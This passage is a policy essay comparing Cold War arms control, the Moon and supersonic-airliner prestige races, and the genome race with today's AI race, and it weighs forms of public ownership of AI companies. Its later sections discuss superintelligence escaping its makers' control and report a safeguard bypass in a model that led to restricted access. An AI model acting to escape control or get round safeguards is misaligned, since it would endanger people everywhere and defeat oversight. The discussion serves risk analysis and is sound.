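The ABM Treaty also took time. When McNamara told Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin in June 1967 that missile defenses would speed up the arms race, Kosygin was bemused, according to the National Security Archive (2021). The Soviet leaders saw nothing wrong with defending their own cities. Five years later they signed a treaty in which they almost gave up missile defense. Missile defenses needed huge radars that took years to build, so satellites could find a violation long before it mattered. In 1983 American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk, which the Soviet government admitted in 1989 was a violation.

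A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had developed multiple warheads largely to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses, and it kept deploying them after the ABM Treaty nearly eliminated those defenses. The Soviet Union followed in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year. Satellite images showed how many silos each country had but not how many warheads were inside, so the competition shifted from launchers to warheads.

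The INF Treaty went further because Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. Banning the missiles completely also made cheating easier to prove, since having even one was a violation. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, concludes from Soviet documents that the Strategic Defense Initiative was not decisive in advancing arms control, though many people credit it with forcing Soviet concessions. The INF Treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

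### The Soviet biological weapons program

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its program. Much of the work took place in a new organization called Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and medicines. The whole program eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons.

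In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no right to inspect the laboratory. They learned how large the Soviet biological weapons program was only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

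Former members of the Soviet program said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Like the scientists on the Manhattan Project in its last months, they were working as fast as they could against a rival that was no longer in the race. Unlike Germany, the United States had stopped openly and signed a treaty, but the Soviets still did not believe it. The program continued partly out of fear, but also because it brought Soviet scientists and generals money and careers.

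### Are two governments easier to stop than several companies?

Some argue that a race between states would be easier to stop than one between companies, because fewer parties would have to agree. The Cold War gives this some support. The INF Treaty, signed by two leaders, bound every service, laboratory and factory in both countries, which no agreement among manufacturers could have done. The Partial Test Ban also survived even though France and China refused to join and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

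But agreement was slow even with only two main parties. The first treaty limiting nuclear tests came 18 years after Hiroshima, and the world's stockpile grew until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads. There were also more than two parties to satisfy, because each government had to bargain with its own military and industry, and often won their support for a limit on one weapon by promising more of another.

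The success of Cold War arms limits depended more on what each side could see than on how many sides there were. Limits held reasonably well for radars and missiles, but the biological weapons ban failed in the Soviet Union because a weapons laboratory could pass for a vaccine plant. AI partly resembles both cases. A satellite can find a large data center as easily as a missile silo, but two governments trying to limit AI would need inspectors, or some technical substitute, to know which models the other was training.

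## Races for prestige: the Moon and supersonic airliners

Some Cold War races had little to do with weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union spent heavily on sending people to the Moon, though neither had much to gain there militarily or commercially. Both also competed with Britain and France to build supersonic airliners. These were largely prestige races, in which states compete mainly to raise their standing in the eyes of others.

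### How a prestige race works

*Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* (Barnhart, 2022) describes prestige as a belief about other people's beliefs. A country has it if everyone thinks that everyone else admires something about that country. A secret achievement, such as a new weapon, can make a state safer but brings it no prestige. States in a prestige race therefore choose projects that are hard to copy, easy to see, and simple enough for people without technical training to understand. They also want to be first, because repeating someone else's feat impresses few people.

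A high price can make a government project more appealing. In *The Price of Prestige*, the political scientist Lilach Gilady compares some government projects to Veblen goods, luxuries that people want more as the price rises. A summary from the University of Toronto gives flashy space programs and weapons that a country cannot maintain as examples. By the same reasoning, cheap projects bring little prestige. A review published by the Independent Institute quotes Gilady's view that peacekeeping is "simply too cheap" to keep the interest of middle-sized powers. In a chapter called "Big Science and the Transits of Venus", Gilady describes an early space race, in which governments sent expeditions across the world to watch Venus pass in front of the Sun.

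Barnhart expects a prestige race to start when a state ranked just below the leader does something striking in a field that the leader's reputation depends on. The leader is usually content with the status quo, so it hesitates until its rank seems in danger and then spends too much.

Sputnik fits this pattern well. Soviet engineers had planned a more advanced satellite, but they built a simple one in about a month to beat the Americans. It carried a radio transmitter and no scientific instruments. President Eisenhower said the satellite did not worry him. It even helped him slightly by setting a precedent for flying satellites over other countries, which he wanted to do for spying. He still asked Congress for another $1.3 billion for missiles, and admitted that two thirds of this was more to calm the public than to meet a real need.

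Paul Musgrave and Daniel Nexon (2018) compare the Apollo Moon program with the huge fleets that China sent across the Indian Ocean between 1405 and 1433. The Yongle emperor, who had taken the throne from his nephew, used the fleets to bring back tribute and envoys from foreign rulers as proof that he was the rightful emperor. Musgrave and Nexon argue that the emperor and President Kennedy both paid for something of little economic or military use because people doubted their claim to lead. Both programs ended after the doubts had passed.

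The comparison with the Chinese voyages helps explain why governments pay for prestige projects, but those voyages were not a race, because nobody was sending rival fleets. A government can want prestige without having a competitor. Showing that there is a race requires evidence that one government is moving faster because of what another is doing.

### Kennedy looks for a race he can win

On April 12, 1961, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Eight days later, in *Memorandum for Vice President*, Kennedy (1961) asked Lyndon Johnson whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a space laboratory, a trip around the Moon, or a landing there. He wanted any program "which promises dramatic results in which we could win," but did not ask what any of these projects would be good for. He also asked whether people were working on existing programs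 24 hours a day and, if not, why not.

The answers pointed to the hardest option, a Moon landing. Dryden's *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator* told the White House that NASA, the American space agency, had no chance of being first with a space laboratory and some chance of being first around the Moon. *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (1961), by the rocket designer, gave the country "an excellent chance" of winning a race to land people on the Moon. A landing would take a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviet Union had, so both countries would have to develop a new one and the Soviet lead would matter much less. Johnson's *Evaluation of Space Program* (1961) named a landing by 1966 or 1967 as the first dramatic project the United States could win.

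On May 25 Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to a Moon landing before the end of the decade. He requested an additional $7 billion to $9 billion over five years (JFK Library, 2020). James Webb, the head of NASA, and Robert McNamara had advised him that such feats brought prestige even when their scientific, commercial or military value did not justify the cost.

The government had some evidence that prestige was at stake. In a survey it took in Western Europe and kept secret, 78 percent of respondents in Britain thought the Soviet Union was ahead in space and 7 percent thought the United States was. It is much less clear whether such opinions affected which side other countries took. Barnhart notes that support for neutrality rose in France after Sputnik, but she also notes that at least one scholar thinks prestige brings states very little influence.

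### The price of six months

On November 21, 1962, Kennedy recorded a meeting with Webb and other officials about whether to speed up Apollo. According to the JFK Library's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, Webb wanted the United States to lead in every kind of space research. Kennedy answered that nearly everything NASA did should be aimed at reaching the Moon before the Russians, and that coming second would be "like being second any time."

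Kennedy told NASA administrator James Webb, "I'm not that interested in space," and said that only beating the Soviet Union could justify spending so much so quickly. He pointed out that the government was spending $7 million on getting fresh water from the sea and $7 billion on space.

The officials then discussed how much an earlier landing would cost. Another $440 million might move the planned date up six months from late 1967, though Webb doubted that the money would save much time. Robert Seamans, another NASA official, warned that a crash program could end up slower if something went wrong. According to a Budget Bureau plan, landing a full year earlier, in late 1966, would have cost an extra $1.7 billion in the first two years.

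The companies building the spacecraft wanted to move faster than NASA did. McDonnell, which made the two-person Gemini capsule, wanted to spend $25 million a month, but Webb had allowed it $16 million. Boeing offered to assign 7,000 people to the first stage of the Moon rocket, for which NASA planned 3,900. Both companies had spare capacity, and McDonnell also hoped to sell Gemini capsules to the Air Force. The contest between states had given private companies a reason to hurry, but NASA, the public agency paying them, held them back, mainly to control costs.

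More money would probably not have helped. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* says the landing craft was not ready until the summer of 1969 because its designers had to solve technical problems that extra staff could not have solved. It also notes that in November 1962 the Soviet Union, which Kennedy was trying to beat, had not yet decided to land anyone on the Moon and did not believe the Americans were serious.

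### The rival seems to drop out

In July 1963 the British astronomer Bernard Lovell returned from a tour of Soviet observatories and reported that the Soviet Union had apparently put off sending people to the Moon. The head of its Academy of Sciences had told him that robots could explore the Moon more cheaply and that nobody knew how to protect a crew from solar radiation. When reporters asked Kennedy whether Apollo would continue if the Soviets quit, he said that he doubted the news and that the program should continue. The Harvard Crimson's *Moon Shot* (1963) reports that he later promised to continue it no matter what.

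Then, on September 20, Kennedy proposed to the United Nations that the two countries go to the Moon together. The JFK Library quotes him asking why the first flight there should be "a matter of national competition." Apollo Explorer's *The Partnership*, which reproduces an official NASA history, reports that his adviser McGeorge Bundy had told him two days earlier to choose between competing and cooperating. Competing meant making every effort to land by 1970. "If we cooperate, the pressure comes off," Bundy wrote.

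*Russ praise president's U.N. speech* (Smith, 1963) reported that Soviet diplomats in the hall seemed delighted. But the Soviet government made no official comment, and its newspapers almost ignored the speech. Khrushchev had already turned down a similar idea when he met Kennedy in Vienna in 1961. Khrushchev's son Sergei later said his father was coming around to it in the fall of 1963, shortly before Kennedy's assassination, but there is little other evidence for this.

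The reports of a Soviet withdrawal made Apollo harder to fund. On October 10 the House voted 302 to 32 to give NASA $612 million less than it had requested. Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history, attributes much of the loss to the rumor that the Soviets had quit. It also reports that the following spring Webb would no longer tell Congress he was confident of a landing within the decade. He said only that it was possible if everything went well.

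The episode comes close to showing what happens when a rival disappears. A widespread belief that the Soviet Union had dropped out of the race led Congress to cut NASA's budget request by a little over a tenth. That was a small cut, given that Kennedy had said rivalry was the only justification for such spending. By 1963 NASA had signed contracts across the country, and many members of Congress had Apollo jobs in their districts. Some members also doubted the rumor, and Khrushchev soon said his country was still going to the Moon.

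Congress did not want to share the victory either. In December it barred NASA from spending money on a joint Moon landing without congressional consent. In *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Independent Offices Appropriation Act*, Johnson (1963) objected that the ban might make other countries doubt America's willingness to cooperate. Congress repeated the ban for several years.

### Rival designers in the Soviet Union

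Sergei Korolev, the engineer behind Sputnik, used Kennedy's announcement to ask for more money, but Khrushchev did not yet approve a Moon landing, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025). Khrushchev approved one in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. He assigned the landing to Korolev and a simpler flight around the Moon to Vladimir Chelomei, the missile designer.

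Korolev also needed engines, and he had fallen out with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine designer. Glushko wanted propellants that are easy to store and ignite on contact with each other but are very poisonous. Korolev refused to put a crew on top of them and wanted kerosene and liquid oxygen. He also believed that Glushko's testimony had helped send him to a labor camp in 1938.

So Glushko built engines for Chelomei, and the two men proposed a Moon rocket of their own. Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, who had made his name with aircraft engines. Kuznetsov's rocket engines were fairly small, so Korolev's N1 rocket needed 30 of them in its first stage, while the American Saturn V had five engines in its first stage. After Khrushchev's fall, Korolev won back part of the work on the flight around the Moon, but he died during surgery in January 1966.

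The Soviet program never built a stand to test the N1's whole first stage on the ground. The rocket flew four times between 1969 and 1972 and failed every time. The second attempt, on July 3, 1969, destroyed the launch pad less than three weeks before Americans landed on the Moon. In 1974 Glushko took over Korolev's old organization and stopped work on the N1. By then the landing program had cost about 4 billion rubles.

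The Soviet state owned every design bureau in this dispute, but its leaders did not make the designers work together. The Americans relied on private contractors, yet their program was more unified because one agency chose the design and controlled the money. The United States also started earlier and spent far more, so the difference in ownership was not the only reason for the result.

After the Soviet Union lost the race to land people on the Moon, its government denied having competed and kept the program secret until 1989. In a prestige race, a state that competed in secret can limit the damage of losing by denying that it took part.

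### Schedules and deaths

Both countries took risks with their crews in order to be first. In October 1964 the Soviet Union put three men in a capsule designed for one, to beat the American two-person flights. The crew had no room for spacesuits and no way to escape if the rocket failed at launch. They returned safely, and the Soviet Union could claim another first.

NASA also cut tests to save time. In 1963 its new head of human spaceflight, George Mueller, calculated that at its current pace the program might not land anyone on the Moon until 1971. He cut the planned uncrewed Saturn V test flights from six to three, and NASA eventually made only two. The shortcut worked, since no one ever died in a Saturn V accident.

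On January 27, 1967, the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died when fire broke out in their Apollo capsule during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA's review board blamed bad wiring, flammable materials, a cabin full of pure oxygen and a hatch that the crew could not open quickly. It criticized NASA and its contractor for poor design and workmanship, and for not treating the rehearsal as dangerous. People who worked on Apollo often named the schedule as the cause, though the board did not. The flight director Gene Kranz recalled telling his staff that they had been too keen on the schedule and had ignored problems they saw every day.

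Three months later, Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes of Soyuz 1, a new Soviet spacecraft, failed. The Soviet inquiry found that the main parachute had stuck in its container. None of the earlier uncrewed test flights had gone properly. The historian Asif Siddiqi describes strong pressure to fly anyway, because the Soviet Union had not launched a crew for two years. A popular story that engineers listed 203 faults and the country's leaders ignored them is much less certain. The evidence of haste is stronger here than for the Apollo fire, because managers knew that the spacecraft had not completed a successful test.

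After the accidents, neither country flew a crew for about a year and a half. A public disaster reduces the prestige a state is competing for, which gives it a reason for caution that a secret weapons program lacks. But the caution did not last. In August 1968 NASA decided to send its next Saturn V around the Moon that December with a crew, although the rocket's most recent flight had suffered serious engine trouble. It did so partly because the landing craft was late and partly because of intelligence that the Soviet Union might send people around the Moon first.

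### Why the money stopped

Apollo cost about $98 billion in 2008 dollars, more than four times as much as the Manhattan Project. Apollo took 2.2 percent of the federal budget at its peak, and NASA as a whole took about 4.4 percent in 1966. NASA's share fell to 1.9 percent in 1970 and about 1 percent in 1975.

Much of this fall had causes unrelated to prestige. Spending peaked three years before the first landing because by then NASA had paid for most of the factories, launch pads and design work. The Vietnam War and new social programs also competed for money.

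But these reasons don't fully explain why the landings themselves stopped. Twelve Americans walked on the Moon between July 1969 and December 1972. NASA had planned three more landings but canceled them in 1970, although it had already built most of the equipment. The Moon was as interesting to scientists as before, and each later landing cost much less than the first, but another one would not have made the American victory any clearer. Musgrave and Nexon treat the way Apollo ended as more evidence that the program was about standing. If the government had wanted scientific or military benefits, it would have had no obvious reason to stop then.

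The end of the race also made cooperation easier. In July 1975 an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit, and their crews shook hands. Congress paid for this mission, though it had forbidden a joint Moon landing while the race was under way.

### The supersonic airliners

On November 29, 1962, Britain and France signed a treaty to build a supersonic airliner, Concorde, and share its estimated cost of £150 million to £170 million. Both feared that American companies would dominate the airliner market. The British government had also applied to join the European Common Market and hoped the project would please France.

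The Concorde treaty between Britain and France had no exit clause. British ministers had worried that France might withdraw, but in 1964 Britain's new Labour government tried to cancel the project. Its lawyers warned that France could sue for heavy damages in the International Court of Justice, and Britain stayed in. Unlike arms treaties, which commit states to hold back, this one committed both states to continue a project that Britain no longer wanted.

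Concorde helped bring the United States into the contest. On June 4, 1963, Pan American, the leading American international airline, announced it had reserved six Concordes. The next day Kennedy announced an American supersonic program. He had been considering one for months, and Najeeb Halaby, the head of the Federal Aviation Agency, had warned him that the country would lose 50,000 jobs if it stayed out. The government offered to pay 75 percent of development costs, up to $750 million, and later raised its share to 90 percent. Boeing won the contract with a design for an airliner bigger and faster than Concorde.

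The Soviet Union started work on its own airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, in 1963. It first flew on December 31, 1968, two months before Concorde. On June 3, 1973, a Tu-144 broke up in front of the crowd at the Paris Air Show, killing its crew of six and eight people on the ground. Investigators never established the cause. The Tu-144 did not carry paying passengers until November 1977, usually flying once a week between Moscow and Alma-Ata. Passengers found it extremely noisy. Another Tu-144 crashed on a test flight in May 1978, and the Soviet airline Aeroflot then ended the service after 55 passenger flights.

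| | Concorde | Tu-144 | Boeing 2707 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight | March 1969 | December 1968 | None |
| Government spending | More than £1 billion on development | Unknown | About $1 billion |
| Reservations by airlines | More than 70 | None outside the Soviet Union | 122 |
| Aircraft built | 20 | 16 | None |
| Passenger service | 1976–2003 | 1977–1978 | None |

The American program ended in March 1971, when both houses of Congress voted against funding it further, the Senate by 51 to 46. Boeing had not finished a prototype. President Nixon and other supporters had warned that the United States would lose its lead in aviation to Concorde and the Tu-144, which were both already flying.

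Opponents had two strong replies. They argued that if airlines really wanted the aircraft, private investors should pay for it. They also objected to the noise. In 1964 the government had flown supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months, making more than 1,200 sonic booms, and about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with the booms. If noise kept the airliner from flying at supersonic speed over land, it would have far fewer routes. Some scientists also feared that a large fleet would damage the ozone layer.

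The European and Soviet programs continued, but the United States lost little by leaving the race. Airlines had paid only small deposits to reserve Concordes, and in January 1973 Pan American and TWA gave up their reservations. Oil prices then rose steeply. In the end, only the state-owned British Airways and Air France took Concorde. They received 14, some for a token price, and the other six never entered regular passenger service. Boeing had borrowed heavily to develop the 747, which flew slower than sound but carried about four times as many people as Concorde. The 747 first flew three weeks before Concorde, and Boeing went on to build more than 1,500.

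Ownership made little difference to who joined this race. The Soviet state owned Tupolev's design bureau, and France owned Sud Aviation, which descended from two of the companies the Popular Front had formed from France's aircraft makers. The British Aircraft Corporation and Boeing were private. All four built or tried to build supersonic airliners that had few customers, because governments paid for them.

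The projects differed in how easily someone could stop them. Congress voted on the money every year, did not own Boeing and had signed no treaty with a partner. Coming second also posed no threat to American security. Americans had just landed on the Moon, and the country's reputation for technology was at its height. Without the landing, Congress would probably have found it harder to quit.

### How far AI resembles these races

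AI has some of the conditions for a prestige race. The United States and China are close rivals, and much of America's standing rests on technology. In 2017 China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Barnhart thinks the announcement is easier to explain as a bid for prestige than as a security measure, because it gave the United States a reason to respond.

In 2022 Barnhart thought AI had not had a "Sputnik moment", partly because most people could not see or understand its breakthroughs. That has changed somewhat, because anyone could try ChatGPT or DeepSeek's R1, which reminded commentators of Sputnik.

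But nobody agrees on what would count as winning in AI. A lead in test scores may last only a few months, and people disagree about what AGI means. A public contest over AI would therefore be harder to settle than a race to land on the Moon, and governments would have less reason to feel they could stop.

Commercial demand is an even larger difference. Congress could shrink Apollo and cancel the American supersonic airliner because the government was paying for almost all of both. The frontier AI companies together have more than a billion users and rely mainly on private money. In 2026, the four technology companies with the biggest building plans may spend about five times what the whole Apollo program cost, adjusted for inflation. Supersonic airliners show that a technology can fail despite government support if customers don't want it, but AI has support from both governments and customers.

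AI also endangers different people than the Moon race did. The astronauts and cosmonauts who died had agreed to take great risks, and nobody expected a failed Moon landing to harm the rest of the world. A badly controlled AI system could harm people everywhere, so the hazard externality is much larger. Some AI failures also happen inside companies, where they do not embarrass a government as a launch-pad fire does.

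A state racing for prestige has some choice about how to impress others, which could make AI safer. A state that fears attack has less choice because it has to answer the particular weapons its rival builds. Barnhart suggests that a government could seek admiration by using AI to solve difficult social problems. Competition over medical results, for example, might alarm a rival less than competition over the most powerful general model, though it could still speed up AI if both kinds of competition used the same models.

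Kennedy considered such alternatives. He said he would have chosen a project such as desalinating seawater if it had been as dramatic as space. He would also have traded space for medical programs or foreign aid, but he did not think Congress would pay for them.

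## What different forms of public ownership would do to the AI race

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Public ownership could change one race, both, or neither, depending on its form.

The table compares five forms of public ownership, starting from the nine companies at or near the frontier in late 2026, five American and four Chinese. An accident could harm people everywhere under any of these forms, so the fourth column shows whose losses the people in charge have reason to consider.

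| | Contestants left | Prize | Losses that count | Agreement with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State holds shares | 9 | About the same | Mainly the company's own | Little change |
| Soft nationalization | 9 | Larger, with military work added | The company's, plus any that officials insist on | Easier to promise, harder to believe |
| One national project | 5, or 2 if China merges its companies too | Largest, because it includes national power | The country's | Depends on what the government wants |
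| Public laboratory beside private ones | 10 | Smaller if the laboratory publishes its work | The country's, in the laboratory only | Little change |
| Laboratory owned by rival states | 8 if two companies merge, 1 if all do | Small between the partners | Both countries' | Needs an agreement to begin with |

### Shares for the state

On June 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies as a one-time tax. The public would get votes, board seats and dividends (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The tax would also apply to new companies once their annual AI sales passed $200 million (Avi-Yonah, 2026, *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*).

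Three days later President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI proposed giving a public fund about 5 percent of its equity, worth about $42.6 billion, and Anthropic instead favored taxes on AI companies, according to GeekWire (2026).

A 5 percent government stake would leave OpenAI's managers with the same reasons to hurry. If only OpenAI gave up shares, the government would also profit when OpenAI beat Google or Anthropic, which would bias it toward OpenAI. CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* reports that Sam Altman suggested other companies give up shares too, which would remove that bias.

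Sanders's plan could do more because it would put the same shareholder on every board. American Action Forum's *AI*, a critique of such stakes, warns that government directors would manage the whole industry instead of helping each company compete. American law already bars one person from serving as a director of two competitors, for much the same reason. The American Action Forum expects government directors to reduce innovation, but someone who wants a slower race could see that as a benefit.

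The benefit would be modest while foreign companies kept competing. Suppose half-ownership made the three home companies in the earlier six-company contest value one another's profits half as much as their own. Total effort would fall only from 100 to 93, and the home country's chance of winning would fall from one half to one third.

Money could also push the government the other way. A state that pays its citizens a dividend from AI shares loses revenue when it slows AI down. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, and if the government covered such losses to protect its investment, it would be paying for the race. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, argue that companies offer stock because they expect to get back more in favorable policies. (This Sanders is the data scientist Nathan Sanders, not the senator.)

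### Control without ownership

The Cairo Review predicts that American control over AI companies will grow in stages. The government would first demand information, such as test results and reports on large data centers. It would then require companies to get permission for some training runs and releases. Finally, it would draw the companies into classified work and give them priority for chips and power. It would seize them outright only if these steps failed or a crisis occurred.

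An early test came in June 2026, when the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly warned officials about a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Nobody had settled who could make the decision, so the White House, the intelligence agencies and the companies improvised.

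The episode shows that a government can delay a model's release without owning any of the company. But a delay does not stop the company from training its next model or using the current one in its own research. Officials who depend on a model for military work may also want the next one sooner.

Such powers would help a government keep a promise to slow its companies down, but they can also make the promise harder to believe. Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and Anthropic engineers working inside the National Security Agency, as proof that American laboratories serve the state. American analysts often say the same of Chinese laboratories, because Beijing steers them through licenses, computing power and contracts. The Cairo Review argues that each side mistakes the other's partial control for full militarization.

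It also argues that Beijing would consider stronger measures if an American laboratory passed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private companies with other priorities. An American move toward state control could therefore lead China to do the same.

### The case for one national project, and the case against

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to win the race to AGI. Most people who argued for nationalization in 2026 had other aims.

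In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few rich owners should not control. He cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and argues that outsiders cannot tell whether such forecasts are sincere or a way to raise share prices. His follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), says that the owners should get nothing and that the Defense Production Act could help take the companies from them.

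US law makes it difficult for the government to seize AI companies. The Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property. In 1952, the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills because Congress had not authorized it, and in 1953 Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse.

The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett made a milder case in The Business Times in May. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) summarizes their case and then responds to it. Baig and Annett compare AI to nuclear technology, which states control because it can supply power or destroy cities. They also fear that a few companies will turn economic power into political power, and they think the public deserves a share of the profits because public money paid for much of the early research.

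Khanna replies that a state can restrict access to a reactor but not to code that people have already downloaded. He accepts that the nuclear comparison partly holds for the most powerful models, but not for chips or ordinary applications. He thinks state laboratories might be safer but would very likely be slower and less capable.

Adam Thierer makes a broader objection in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He sees competition as a way to discover which ideas work, and expects officials to replace it with political choices about which companies and methods to support. He opposes government equity stakes as well as full ownership, and prefers broad taxes and general rules.

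According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that nationalization would give the lead to foreign competitors because governments have a poor record with advanced software. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he says the biggest danger is that the government with the most powerful AI becomes "the bad guy itself."

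Cowen's two worries apply to different outcomes, since a government project that falls behind will not have the most powerful AI. The first worry also matters less to someone who wants AI to slow down, provided that foreign rivals slow down too. And governments can move very fast when they badly want results, as with the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

Advocates of public ownership mainly cite wealth, power and safety at home. Even if they are right about all three, a national project could still race China. People disagree even on the left about what a new owner would change. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public built AI and should own it, while Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that AI would remain a tool for cheapening labor under public ownership.

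### "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a government's best reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. They take their first two premises from people who favor a race:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons.
2. Governments understand this and put their own survival first.
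3. A government that is about to lose such a race therefore has reason to steal the technology or attack the project before it is finished.
4. An AI able to defeat any army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. It would also have to improve very suddenly to outrun every rival, which would leave little time to learn how to control it.
5. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country's army, courts and legislature, so a democracy could win the race and stop being one.

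They conclude that both states would be better off if neither raced.

The third premise could fail in only three ways. A government's rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the government would have no one to race. The government might keep its project secret, which is unlikely when the project needs enormous data centers. Or the rival might hold off on attacking because it thinks it can still win, but then the race is close and neither side has time to spare for safety.

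Katzke and Futerman call the resulting game a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. In this example, a state should therefore hold back if *q* is above one ninth, so inspections could be far from perfect and still give it enough reason to do so.

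That threshold is low because a state gains little by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be at least 50 percent sure that its rival would not race. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and a state would do better to race even if it were certain that its rival would not.

They also give an example in which a government races despite the danger. It sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the government doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead. By the same reasoning, an agreement that cut the chance of China building it to below 10 percent would change the government's decision.

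The argument works well against people who accept its first two premises. Someone who doubts the first premise, as James Fearon does, has less reason to fear a race but also less reason to start one. The second premise is weaker than it looks because a government that saw less danger than its rival would still want to race, as in the RAND game.

The hope for inspections also depends on people being able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI. Katzke and Futerman themselves think controls on AI in general would fail because civilian and military uses are too mixed. In 2026, the companies closest to superintelligence are approaching it by building models that they also sell to the public. An agreement that banned only government projects would leave these companies free to continue.

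A national project would make the trap more dangerous, since China could no longer treat the American lead as a commercial one. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare such a project with lightly regulated private development. They rate the risk of losing control as high in both cases. They rate the national project's risk of misuse as lower, because fewer people would have access, but its risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule as higher. These ratings are judgments, and Barnett and Scher favor a third option, an international halt.

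### A public laboratory beside private ones: the genome race

A government could also build its own laboratory and leave the companies alone, or it might come to own one without having planned to. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes that the state take over both companies if investors abandon them, which would leave Google, Meta and xAI as private competitors.

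The race to read the human genome was one such contest. In 1990 the US government began the Human Genome Project, which aimed to read all three billion letters of human DNA by 2005 for about $3 billion. Laboratories in Britain and several other countries took part. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and an equipment maker announced a company, soon named Celera, that would do the job in three years for about a tenth of the price. It planned to sell access to its data and patent some of the genes.

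The public side responded within days, when the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, doubled its funding for the work. That fall the American agencies moved their finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft by 2001. In March 1999 they moved the draft's deadline up to the spring of 2000. Officials arranged for the two sides to tie, and President Clinton presented both drafts at the White House on June 26, 2000. The public draft still had well over 100,000 gaps, and the project did not finish until April 2003.

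The public laboratories did not make the genome race less intense. They had no shareholders, but they had a strong reason not to come second because they wanted to keep the genome free for everyone. The private company also sped up the public project, which critics of nationalization could cite in favor of competition.

The public genome project reduced what its rival, Celera, could earn from the genome. The project's laboratories posted new data within 24 hours, and Celera could use that data but could not easily charge for it. In March 2000 Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, called for free access to the raw genome, and Celera's shares fell by about a fifth in a day. Celera later turned to developing drugs. The economist Heidi Williams found in 2013 that genes Celera had held as private property led to 20 to 30 percent less later research and product development than genes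 that were public from the start.

The comparison with AI is weakest on safety, because scientists could correct a hurried draft of the genome later and its mistakes endangered almost nobody. A public AI laboratory that published its best models would reduce what companies gain by coming first, but it would also give those models to criminals and foreign armies. A laboratory that only tested models and studied safety would avoid this problem and would not add a tenth competitor to the race.

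### A laboratory owned by rivals

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the two governments to jointly back one laboratory. They doubt that AI disarmament would work, because giving up advanced AI would mean losing new medicines and wealth, while giving up missiles frees money for other things. But a leader could share its model with a rival, since software can be copied at almost no cost. If both countries always had the best model, neither could use a lead to dominate the other.

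A simple promise to share would fail because either side could keep a better model secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging a top laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and giving the merged laboratory enough money and talent to stay ahead of everyone else. It would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country. Each government would also get about half of the computing power for running models, since a model is of little use without chips.

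There are serious practical obstacles:

- The laboratory would have to outrun the seven remaining companies. If Google overtook it, China would again fear an American lead. So it would have to race, absorb the others or persuade both governments to restrain them.
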